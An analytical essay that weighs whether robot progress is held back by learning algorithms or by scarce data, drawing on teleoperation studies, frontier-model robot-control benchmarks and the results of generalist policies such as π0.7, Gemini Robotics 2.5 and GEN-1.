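Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that "robotics is an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem".

1. With very little training, people can learn to teleoperate existing robots and do useful work.
2. The robots are therefore good enough, and a humanlike learner needs little practice with them.
3. If AI learned as people do, robotics would be largely solved.
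4. AI doesn't yet learn that way, so developers have to visit a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

Patel accepts that robots lack data. He denies that this reveals a limit on knowledge, because a better learner wouldn't need so much.

Robotics takes up one paragraph of Patel's essay, which is mostly about office work. AI companies build practice environments to teach their models particular tools, such as web browsers and Excel, whereas people don't practise using every program they might need. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described checking whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many such small tasks. Employees are valuable because nobody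 has to build a training programme for each task.

### How quickly beginners learn

Patel gives no figures for "very little training". Two experiments offer a rough idea, though both involved driving a robot, not using its hands.

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees without much experience of robots spent a day working with four-legged robots. They first used the manufacturer's controller to make a robot bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. With some practice, they could nudge the ball back gently, which meant noticing when it drifted and working out how to correct the next command. This phase was meant to familiarise them with the robot, so Anthropic did not study how their skill grew with practice.

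In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), three people operated a small wheeled robot through a web interface. They didn't know the tasks or the building's layout beforehand, but still completed 95% of the tasks on average.

Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test involved real manipulation, but its operators had already practiced for hundreds of hours on other robots. To test Patel's claim properly, researchers would have to give a two-armed robot to people who had never teleoperated anything and record their success hour by hour.

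### What an operator already knows

An adult who controls a robot for the first time has spent decades handling objects, and evolution may have built in some skill before that. Quick learning could therefore reflect how much the person already knew. Similarly, Google's On-Device model can adapt to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples, but it learned manipulation through extensive training beforehand.

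One reply is that a lifetime of experience isn't very large by the standards of robot datasets. A 25-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 146,000 waking hours. Generalist AI trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of data and still needed more than 550 hours of task recordings for its best results. By this count, people learn more from fewer hours, even if their whole lives are treated as training data.

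But the hours aren't equivalent. A person's experience includes touch and comes from a single body, and even a baby chooses what to reach for next. The comparison suggests that people have better sample efficiency, meaning they need less data or practice to reach a given level of skill, but it can't show how much of that advantage comes from a better algorithm and how much from better data.

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have added, as Erdil argued. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or about 775 megabytes. That is far too little to store the settings of individual synapses, so the details of an adult's skill must come mostly from learning.

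This doesn't rule out useful inborn knowledge, which may be compact. A foal can walk within hours of its birth. The genome's 775 megabytes could hold a neural network with nearly 400 million parameters if it stored nothing else. The genome may also contain learning rules that suit hands and solid objects well, in which case it would be hard to say whether evolution supplied knowledge or an algorithm.

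People can also learn to use tools that evolution could not have prepared them for, such as an excavator's levers. The Butter-Bench operators managed with an interface that Sharrock and colleagues had designed for language models. So people don't need inborn knowledge of particular controls. But they do bring knowledge of how objects behave, and some of Anthropic's volunteers had presumably used a game controller before.

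If people know how objects behave and can apply this through any tool, the objection to Patel only partly supports a knowledge bottleneck. The operator relies on stored knowledge but acquired it once and uses it for many machines and jobs, whereas the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis holds that each domain needs its own knowledge. An algorithm that could reuse knowledge as widely as people do would need much less new data for each task.

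### What to expect from general-purpose models

General-purpose frontier models have learned a great deal about the world, mostly without robots. This allows a different test, in which developers keep improving these models while the supply of robot data stays fixed.

If each domain needs its own store of knowledge, the models should get better at planning household work, which people have often described in writing, but remain poor at moving a robot's arm until somebody records more arm movements. If the learning algorithm is the main limit, a better general learner should also get better at moving the arm from a few examples or its own mistakes.

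Developers improve frontier models with more data as well as better methods, and outsiders can't check whether the new data include robot recordings. An improvement in arm control would count against the idea that robots need vast numbers of such recordings. It wouldn't prove that the algorithm had improved, since the model might have learned the relevant knowledge from other data, such as three-dimensional designs.

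### Planning without difficult movements

Butter-Bench tests planning by removing almost all the need for motor skill. The robot has wheels and no arms. A language model can command it to drive a certain distance, turn, take a photo or go to a point on a map, and can exchange messages with people. The task is to fetch butter in a home-like setting. Sharrock and colleagues tested the whole errand and five parts of it, giving every model five attempts at each.

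| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole errand | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Finding the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Working out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Noticing that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Waiting until the user confirms the pick-up | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Planning a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
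| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Even the 60% for route planning overstates the model's ability. Sharrock and colleagues attribute it to luck, because models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, regardless of walls. After several failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted around a corner and ended up close enough to finish.

A shortage of motor recordings can't explain these failures. The models had presumably read many descriptions of homes, maps and polite behaviour, yet could not use them reliably. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which had extra training for reasoning about robots, averaged 27%, or 8 successes in 30 attempts, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that the extra training helped.

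Planning and programming have improved quickly since then. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not complete the Project Fetch tasks alone, and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with Opus 4.7. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without AI had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude's help had taken 181. Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes on average, with almost no human help. Ilie and colleagues say Anthropic had made no concerted effort to make the models better at robotics.

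These tasks included reading the robot's sensors and writing software to detect the ball, so they mainly required the kind of knowledge that people publish online. In the last step, Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but controlled it too poorly to bring it back. The volunteers had done this by hand, but they too failed to program the robot to do it alone. A researcher with more experience of robotics succeeded. One person's success is only slight evidence, but it suggests that specialist knowledge made a difference even when the learner was human and the robot was the same.

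### Moving the arm

In July 2026, general-purpose models still performed badly when they had to choose a robot arm's movements. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave models camera images and force readings from a simulated arm and had them choose how its hand should move next. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. MolmoAct, a VLA trained on robot data, scored 86% on the same family of tasks, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the simulation paused while the model worked out its next move.

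We would expect that gap if robot control needed its own data. But Berman and colleagues also measured how models improved with practice. They invented a game that no model could have seen in training, a kind of pinball in which the player uses flippers to keep a ball in the air. In this game and in balancing a pendulum, older and newer Claude models did about equally well on average on their first attempts, but the newer ones improved much more on later attempts. A model's stored knowledge doesn't change during such a test, so progress between attempts measures learning more directly than the final score does. These were toy problems, though, and one new model, Mythos Preview, also did better on its first attempts at the pendulum.

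GPT-6 Astra came out two months later. The robot-testing group Robocurve asked models to put a block into a bowl, and Understanding Robots reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at what appears to be the same test. Astra also used an arm costing about $150 to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, checking its work through a camera, and copied a new task from one video of a person doing it.

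The same model succeeded only twice in 20 attempts at fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot.

Fable 5 and Astra come from different companies and may differ in many ways besides general capability. *VIA* (2026) compared only OpenAI models, using the same robot-control software for each. Success rose from 38% with Terra 5.6 to 73% with Sol 5.6, a more capable model of the same generation, and to 100% with Astra. In the paper's simulated tasks, giving the agents example waypoints as text raised success from 62% to 76% for Claude Code and from 68% to 74% for OpenAI's Codex. A more capable model therefore seems to have helped more than a few examples did, although a list of waypoints contains far less information than a large set of robot recordings.

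However, planning and manipulation don't improve at the same rate. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 157 planning tasks, 182 manipulation tasks, and questions about the spatial layout of a scene. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Spatial questions | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
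| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Fable (Anthropic) | 62.0% | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Sol (OpenAI) | 60.7% | 44.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |

Across all ten models, planning and manipulation scores correlate at about 0.76, so better planners were usually better at manipulation. But Opus 5.5 had the highest manipulation score despite planning much worse than Astra. Qwen-Max answered spatial questions about as well as Astra but completed less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks, so understanding a scene is evidently not enough to act in it. Some agents reached the first goals of a task and then lost control of the object or stopped before finishing. Each model had only one attempt at each planning and manipulation task, and Huang and colleagues did not give every model the same limits on manipulation,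 so small differences between scores mean little.

Other studies report results similar to Astra's advantage over a learned policy in the BEHAVIOR simulator. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports that an agent succeeded at 73.2% of short tasks, more than any other policy it compared. The agent had no robot-specific training, but received a written description of each task based on one recorded example. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) cites several other studies in which frontier agents outperformed specialised policies, but adds that these agents still have trouble carrying out physical movements.

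### The knowledge built into the interface

Astra usually chooses where the gripper should go, and conventional software works out the joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics. In tests reported in *Embo-Harness* (2026), Astra succeeded 20% of the time when it had to command the joints directly, and 40% of the time when it had to specify an action for every frame of the movement instead of a target several frames ahead. *Embo-Harness* concludes from the drop in performance that Astra's skill doesn't come mainly from learned knowledge of robot movements.

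This makes it less likely that Astra does well because OpenAI secretly trained it on many robot recordings. The model seems to combine a good understanding of space with software that already contains the arm's geometry. That geometry is also knowledge of robotics, though engineers wrote it as equations and didn't need recordings to teach it.

The contribution of such software varies between experiments. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models that control robots by writing programs, and found that success fell as the researchers removed functions designed by people. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) connected an unmodified Claude agent to three simulated benchmarks. The agent performed almost as well as VLAs trained on up to 100 demonstrations per task. But the agent and the VLAs received different observations, so the comparison doesn't show that general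 knowledge substituted for 100 demonstrations.

Ready-made functions can also hurt performance. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests that Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, ran on a two-armed robot. When Astra could only choose from predefined movements described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test. When it guided the robot from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

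The results since September 2026 are therefore hard to reconcile with a strict version of the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis, which says a robot needs many recordings before it can do even simple jobs. They fit a looser version much better, in which a model gathers knowledge about space and objects from many sources and applies it to robots. The results also don't show that Astra learns as people do. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so Astra may simply bring more knowledge to the task, as the adult operator does in the objection to Patel.

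### Michael's case for a sudden leap

Shortly before Astra's release, Amelia Michael argued in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), published by the American think tank FAI, that progress in robotics depended only weakly on improvements in frontier models. Robot policies often contain a small vision-language model that interprets instructions and identifies objects. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix used one with 7 billion. Once such a model can find a cup on a table, Michael wrote, a better one doesn't necessarily help the robot pick up the cup. New frontier models therefore had little effect on robotics, where laboratories were mostly trying to scale up their own models with their own data.

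She thought this could change once frontier models became capable enough. The models might control robots themselves, probably by making the larger decisions and leaving moment-to-moment movement to smaller policies. They might also help researchers train much better policies by building realistic simulations, recovering the actions missing from existing videos or inventing new training methods. Either route could avoid the need for ever more robot recordings. A forecast based on how robots improve with more data could then badly underestimate their progress.

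Astra arrived 17 days after FAI published the article, and its results support the first route for slow, simple tasks. The second route also has some early evidence. The press report *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes ENPIRE, a system from June 2026 in which coding agents develop robot training methods, test them on several real machines at once, and keep the changes that raise the success rate. The agents also read research papers and examine records of failed attempts. ENPIRE automates part of a roboticist's job and speeds up physical experiments, but it still depends on them.

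Michael raised objections to her own argument. Advanced robots might need data that people can collect only through long hours of teleoperation. As possible evidence of this, she noted that coding agents had not dramatically accelerated robotics, though they were already very useful in neighbouring fields. Ordinary VLA training might also succeed first, in which case help from frontier models would matter little.

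Her claim that better vision-language models add little to robot policies is also open to doubt. Understanding Robots reports that the largest version of Google's RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, was the most capable but could issue only one to three commands a second. Later developers chose much smaller models, which respond faster. The weak coupling Michael describes may therefore partly reflect the need for speed, not just the limited value of a better model.

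Speed is still the main practical obstacle to controlling robots with frontier models. Astra pauses for seconds before each movement. When someone had it directly control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, the robot lasted five seconds. Berman and colleagues estimate that direct control of a legged robot would take about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested managed fewer than one every two seconds. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student quoted by Understanding Robots, expects robots to keep a small model on board, partly because the internet connection may fail. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks it is "totally possible" that a single large model could handle both reasoning and movement.

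*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) proposes reducing the delay by having the frontier model write programs for complete motions and then decide which one to run, instead of choosing every small step. This may work well for movements that the model can plan in advance.

Slowness doesn't easily explain the trouble with the puzzle piece, which presumably lay still while Astra worked out its next move. Huxiu attributes that failure to fine contact and control of force. If so, faster chips won't fix it. The simulations Michael has in mind won't either, unless a model can work out the friction between the piece and the slot. It may be able to infer this from general physics, or learn it from a few failed attempts as a person would, but otherwise somebody will have to measure it.

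## What generalist robot policies have achieved since 2024

Frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra are new to robot control, but several companies have been improving generalist robot policies since 2024. These policies learn from physical recordings to do many tasks, often on several kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and Generalist AI have each released a series of them, so we can compare versions and ask what made the later ones better. Gains mainly from more data would support the claim that data scarcity held robots back, whereas gains mainly from better training would mean that earlier training had made poor use of the data companies already had.

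A new task, a new object, a new room and a new robot body each test something different, but companies tend to call success in any unfamiliar situation "generalisation". A robot that already wipes tables needs to learn less to wipe one in a new kitchen than to peel carrots. How much the robot trained on the task just before the test also matters.

### How the π models produce movements

Physical Intelligence introduced π0, its first general policy, in October 2024. It combined a pretrained vision-language model with a smaller network, called the action expert, that generates movements. The company still uses this design in π0.7, released in April 2026, whose vision-language model has about 4 billion parameters and whose action expert has 860 million, according to Ai and colleagues. The vision-language model processes the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the written instruction.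 The action expert uses the result to generate the next 50 commands. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new set based on more recent images.

Generating a movement is difficult partly because there is often more than one good answer. A hand can reach around a bottle on the left or on the right. If the recordings show both, a network that minimises its average error may aim for the middle and knock the bottle over. The action expert avoids this with a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into one plausible movement. In the usual version, training mixes a recorded movement A with random noise ε:

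x = τ × A + (1 − τ) × ε

τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement, given x, τ, the images and the instruction. When the robot is working, π0.7 starts with fresh noise and takes five steps in the predicted directions. Depending on the noise, it may end up with the path to the left of the bottle or the path to the right, but should rarely end up with one between them.

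A full calculation takes π0.7 between 38 and 127 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centres.

### Unfamiliar homes and practice

π0.5 followed in April 2025 and added the separate stage that chooses each next step in words. Its main achievement was to do familiar chores in unfamiliar homes, almost as well as if it had trained there. Levine, in his interview with Patel, recalled that the team also found a cheaper way to teach the robot during this project. Once the policy was good enough, a person could improve it by standing beside the robot and telling it which object to pick up next, without controlling its arms.

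Robots trained by imitation often succeed only some of the time. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that the demonstrations never covered, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Physical Intelligence tried to solve this with π*0.6, which learns from the robot's own attempts. Copying those attempts alone would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes, so a person corrected it when it went wrong, and reinforcement learning helped the policy favour behaviour that led to success.

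The company trained separate π*0.6 specialists to make espresso, build cardboard boxes and fold laundry. Each became more reliable at its task after a lot of practice, which is different from being able to do new tasks. Practice is also hard to classify as either data or method. Every attempt adds a recording, but the robot makes the recordings itself, and only a training method that can learn from failure can use them.

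### How π0.7 learns from good and bad recordings

Developers often discard recordings in which the person teleoperating the robot works slowly or drops things, because a policy that imitates them picks up the same faults. Ai and colleagues kept these recordings and labeled each with its length, as a measure of speed. Annotators also scored each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and marked the parts where the robot made a mistake. These labels let π0.7 learn what a careless fold looks like without treating it as an example to follow. When π0.7 controls a robot, it always receives the labels for top quality and no mistakes, along with a target time shorter than the length of about 85% of the recordings of that task.

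The policy can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. At each step in generating a movement, it predicts one direction with the labels and another without them, then combines them:

direction = with labels + β × (with labels − without labels)

Physical Intelligence used values of β between 1.3 and 2.2. A higher β pushes the robot's movement further towards what distinguishes good recordings from average ones.

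With these labels, the company could train on failed demonstrations and on attempts by its earlier models, including π*0.6's practice runs. It also added pictures of the scene a few seconds ahead, which helped π0.7 fold shirts on an unfamiliar robot. In training, many of these pictures were later images from the same recording. While the robot works, a separate 14-billion-parameter image model generates a new picture at least every four seconds.

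The pictures helped most when an instruction conflicted with the patterns in the robot's training data. The recordings showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave, but never the other way. When asked to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the robot did well only with the generated pictures.

Ai and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effects of data and method unusually well. They ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. They trained two models on each set, one with labels and one without. Adding worse demonstrations kept improving performance when the models were trained with labels, but could reduce it when they weren't.

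Each pair of models learned from the same recordings, so the labels determined whether the additional data helped or did harm. This is evidence that robots can get more out of existing data. The improvement isn't purely algorithmic, though, because people had to watch and judge the recordings, and their judgements are also knowledge about the task. The experiment covered only one kind of task.

Another experiment changed the variety of the training data but kept the method and the amount the same. Removing the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks made π0.7 much worse at short tasks it had not trained on. A model trained without a random 20% did significantly better. So variety mattered more than the number of recordings, as it did when Lin and colleagues tested mugs and computer mice in different rooms.

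π0.7 matched the π*0.6 specialists at espresso, boxes and laundry without any extra training on those tasks. At building boxes and folding the most difficult laundry, it achieved more successes per hour. But its training data included the specialists' own attempts. When the researchers left out recordings of earlier models at work, π0.7 did worse at all these tasks, and it also did worse when they left out the labels. One policy had learned to do the work of several, but much of the skill came from models that had practised each task separately.

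The tests in new rooms and on new tasks are better evidence of generality. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 or π0.6. It could also push down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, spin a desk fan and wipe headphones, although the company had not collected recordings of those tasks.

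### The air-fryer dispute

Physical Intelligence's best-known example of a new task is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a small oven with a basket that slides out like a drawer. The robot has to open the air fryer, pick up the potato, put it in the basket and close the air fryer. When π0.7's only instruction was to load the potato, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Ai and colleagues' announcement.

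When a person then gave the robot one short instruction at a time, it did much better. After several sessions, the company used the instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. The robot could then load the air fryer on its own about as well as it had with coaching, even though nobody had teleoperated it to teach it the task.

The dispute is about whether the task was new. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings that it describes as showing a robot closing an air fryer in a home. It also found recordings of a Franka arm in DROID, a public collection of robot data. The company considers all of these quite different from what its own robot did. But The Decoder pointed out that the Franka arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside, which is almost the same job with a different object.

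Accounts differ on how many recordings there were. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* mentions only one recording of a robot closing an air fryer, plus the one with the bottle. It quotes Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, who says it is "very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from". Ai and colleagues also acknowledge in their paper that similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets.

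Together, these recordings covered opening, loading and closing an air fryer. The criticism is therefore fair, because π0.7 did not work out how to use an unfamiliar appliance. But it did more than replay a memorised recording. Training on the bottle clip had not been enough for it to follow the plain command, and that clip showed a different kind of robot. The coach's instructions gave the order of the steps, and the policy produced movements that suited its own arms and a potato instead of a bottle.

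Ai and colleagues argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that its practical value is the same whether or not the parts are new. This is reasonable for someone who wants a robot to use an air fryer. Whether the parts are new matters more for predicting what the robot will be able to do next, because a policy that recombines known movements will struggle with a task that needs a movement nobody recorded.

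A direct test would be to remove every air-fryer recording, retrain π0.7 and repeat the coaching. Ai and colleagues don't report doing this. The test would be expensive, and it would be hard to be sure of finding every relevant clip.

For the coached task, the knowledge the robot lacked was a short plan that a person could give in words, which takes much less work than recording hundreds of demonstrations. Coaching worked only because earlier recordings had taught π0.7 to grasp objects, pull handles and follow detailed instructions. The earlier models in the tests could not follow the coaching well enough to benefit much from it.

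### Gemini Robotics from tabletops to factories

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its first Gemini Robotics model in March 2025, after training it mainly on data from two-armed ALOHA 2 robots. Its examples of the model's tasks included folding origami and packing a snack into a ziplock bag. It also showed the model controlling two Franka arms. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 1.5 that September, which was trained on data from several kinds of robot and worked with a separate planning model.

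These versions handled objects on tables and, when controlling a humanoid, moved only its upper body. Version 2, from July 2026, could also make a humanoid walk and crouch. Parada writes that its planning model can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

Google DeepMind announced version 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the company tested it on more than 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs and moving liquid with a pipette. It succeeded 30% to 100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task, and worked 20% to 30% faster. The number of tasks is weak evidence of how well the model handles new ones. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) first describes them as new tasks that robots can learn in weeks, but later as tasks on which Google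 evaluated the model.

The improvements are relative, so they can't apply equally to every task version 2 could do. A success rate above about 77% can't rise by 30%. According to Humanoid Guide, version 2 succeeded at precise insertion with a gripper 89.6% of the time, so even perfect performance would be an improvement of only about 12%. Google's range must therefore come from harder tasks, or from averages over groups of tasks.

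The factory test used Apollo 2 humanoids on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Infobae describes the work as kitting, which means sorting parts for someone else to assemble, while a less detailed account in UA.News describes it as assembling components. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each vehicle required. It succeeded 96% of the time in what Google calls a pilot.

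Neither Infobae nor UA.News reports how many attempts the 96% figure is based on, how long the robots worked or how often people had to help. Google DeepMind's product page for the model gives no figures. Infobae says the robot could correct problems without human help, but people may still have intervened during the pilot. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%.

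It is also unclear what counted as one success. If it was placing a single bracket, and a tray held 20, a robot with a 96% success rate would fill only 44% of trays without an error, assuming that errors were independent and the robot never corrected them. A 96% success rate at filling whole trays would be much more impressive.

The robots also trained for this job. Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo, said the models improved greatly over a few weeks of additional training and then lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. The pilot is evidence that a trained skill can carry over to a working factory, but it doesn't show that the robot could learn the job there by itself.

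Google changed several things between versions 2 and 2.5. Gemini 4 Argon, the company's general-purpose model, generated thousands of simulated trials from camera recordings of real scenes and helped researchers work out why tasks failed. Infobae also reports that Google used a Chinese dataset of 5,000 hours of manipulation to give different robots a shared sense of touch. If the touch data caused much of the improvement, that would support Brooks's view that robots had been learning from the wrong kind of data, but the reports don't compare the model with and without the touch data.

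Better hands can't easily explain the improvement, because both versions used Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands and the Franka Duo with simple grippers.

Progress may be slower from here. Google DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said it would be difficult to eliminate the last 4% of errors in repetitive work, according to UA.News. Parada said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and being able to do a wide range of tasks.

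### Generalist's one-hour and one-demonstration results

Generalist AI released GEN-1 in April 2026. The company pretrained both GEN-0 and GEN-1 on recordings of people wearing low-cost devices, without any robot data. It then trained GEN-1 on each task using about an hour of robot recordings, so the model had to adapt to the robot's body and learn the task at the same time.

| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
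|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist AI reports average success rates of 19% without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. These match the averages of the three tasks in the table, so the comparison seems to rest on those tasks. The company says some of the other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

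If the task recordings were the same in each case, the difference between 19% and 64% shows how much the robot gained from recordings of people. That would be strong evidence that a lot of physical experience helps, even when it comes from a different body. The difference between GEN-0 and GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist increased the data and computing power, changed the pretraining, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and introduced new ways of running the model.

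Generalist does not say how many attempts the 99% figures are based on, but it describes long runs without human intervention. GEN-1 serviced robot vacuums and folded boxes 200 times each, packed phones 100 times, folded T-shirts 86 times and packed blocks 1,800 times. Even 100 successes in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of about 97%.

The robot completed the run of 1,800 blocks without intervention, but it may have failed on some attempts and recovered. If each attempt had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of 1,800 successes in a row would be about 1 in 70 million. The robot must therefore have been much more reliable than 99% at this task, or it must have made some mistakes and carried on without help, which is a useful ability in a factory.

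GEN-1 was also faster than GEN-0 and π0, folding a box in about 12 seconds while they took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. Generalist says its models learn from experience to work faster than the demonstrations. Some of this speed may come from the pretraining data, since people wearing the devices can move more naturally than people teleoperating a robot.

Generalist tested how much its next model could learn from a single demonstration. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, including twisting the lid off a jar. The demonstration lasts 3 to 12 seconds, according to the technology site tbreak, and can come from a person using hand-held grippers or from the robot itself. The model keeps the demonstration in its short-term memory and tries to imitate it, without any change to its parameters.

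The average rose to 83% when the company trained the model briefly on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. In one test reported by Electronics For You, the model had one example of emptying a pencil pouch and another of retrieving money. It joined them into a single sequence and added movements that were in neither. Generalist describes the ten tasks as simple and short, and the pretraining recordings may well have included similar activities.

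Generalist says that it did not use a training method designed to make its model learn from one example. If so, that ability came from training on a very large number of other examples. Enough data can apparently make a network learn faster, so it is difficult to treat better learning and more data as rival explanations. The model still needed far more pretraining than a person needs to learn how to open a jar.

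### How much was new in each test

In tests, generalist robot policies succeed most often on familiar tasks or after specific training, and less often on less familiar tasks or with very little training.

| Test | What was new | Training for the task | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 doing chores | Homes and the objects in them | Chores in other homes | Almost as good as a model trained in the test homes |
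| π0.7 on familiar tasks | Little | Recordings of the tasks, but no separate final training | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 folding shirts on the UR5e | Combination of task and robot | Folding on other robots only | 80% |
| π0.7 on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot | Task, or robot for that task | None collected deliberately | 60% to 80% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorting parts | Factory | A few weeks of further training | 96% |
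| GEN-1 on three tasks | Robot body; perhaps the task | About one hour of robot data for each | 99% |
| GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks | Task, at least in part | One demonstration | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 after brief training | Task, at least in part | Five minutes of data for each | 83% |

The rows don't form a ranking, because each company chose its own tasks, and sorting brackets and folding shirts differ in difficulty. The reported tests also don't show whether GEN-1 could keep its 99% success rate in an unfamiliar building, or whether the Mercedes-Benz robots could handle parts they had not trained on.

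### What changed between versions

Companies rarely change one thing at a time, because they want the best possible model.

| Step | What changed | What apparently stayed the same | What cannot be separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 to π0.5 | Recordings from many homes; choosing the next step in words | Short written descriptions of tasks | Data and method |
| π0.6 to π*0.6 | The robot's own attempts; human corrections; reinforcement learning | The starting model | Data and method, since practice involves both |
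| π0.6 to π0.7 | Recordings of mixed quality; labels; generated pictures; memory of recent images | Two-fingered grippers | Most of the overall gain, though separate tests isolate the labels and the variety of data |
| Gemini Robotics 2 to 2.5 | Simulations; touch data; probably other training changes | Robots and hands | The effects of data, method and base model |
| GEN-0 to GEN-1 | Nearly twice as much data; more computing power; new methods for training and running the model | No robot data in pretraining | Data, computing power and method |

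The base model also changed during the π series, from one with 3 billion parameters in π0 to one with 4 billion in π0.7. Physical Intelligence had more money to spend on operators, annotators and chips, so its results can't show whether a poorer company with the same ideas would have progressed as quickly.

The laundry experiment is the clearest exception, because it kept the recordings fixed and changed only whether the model received labels. AgiBot's experiment with several predictions for each recording also improved performance without changing the data. Both experiments show that current methods waste some of the data. Neither produced a robot that learns as quickly as a person, so they show that better training helps modestly, but not how much it could eventually help.

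### Forecasts that can now be checked

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Levine said he hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing a task people wanted done, well enough for real use. Dyna's towel-folding robots had paying clients by early 2026, so this has happened in a narrow sense. The standard was easy to meet, since warehouse robots were already doing useful work when he spoke. His median estimate of about five years for a robot that can run a household can't be checked until around 2030.

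The company Generalist predicted in April 2026 that each new task would need less data as its models improved. GEN-1.5 supports this, since it reached 83% reliability with five minutes of data per task, while GEN-1 used about an hour. But GEN-1 reached 99% reliability, and its tasks seem to have been longer. Generalist hasn't shown that five minutes of data is enough to match GEN-1's reliability on the same tasks.

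Around the start of 2026, the writer Jacob Rintamaki made a bolder forecast in *The One Nine Thesis*. He wrote that by the end of the year robots "could be" able to handle objects at human speed, with at least 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world. He called the claim very provocative and acknowledged that the tests needed to check it were still primitive.

Rintamaki reasoned that developers could improve robots without relying on huge teams of teleoperators by using simulation, internet video, first-person recordings and more computing power while the robot was working, all together. For example, the robot maker 1X had used only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation, and he thought that some of these sources could grow more than a hundredfold within the year. GEN-1, which learned mostly from people wearing recording devices, and Gemini Robotics 2.5, which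 used simulations made by a general-purpose model, fit this part of his argument.

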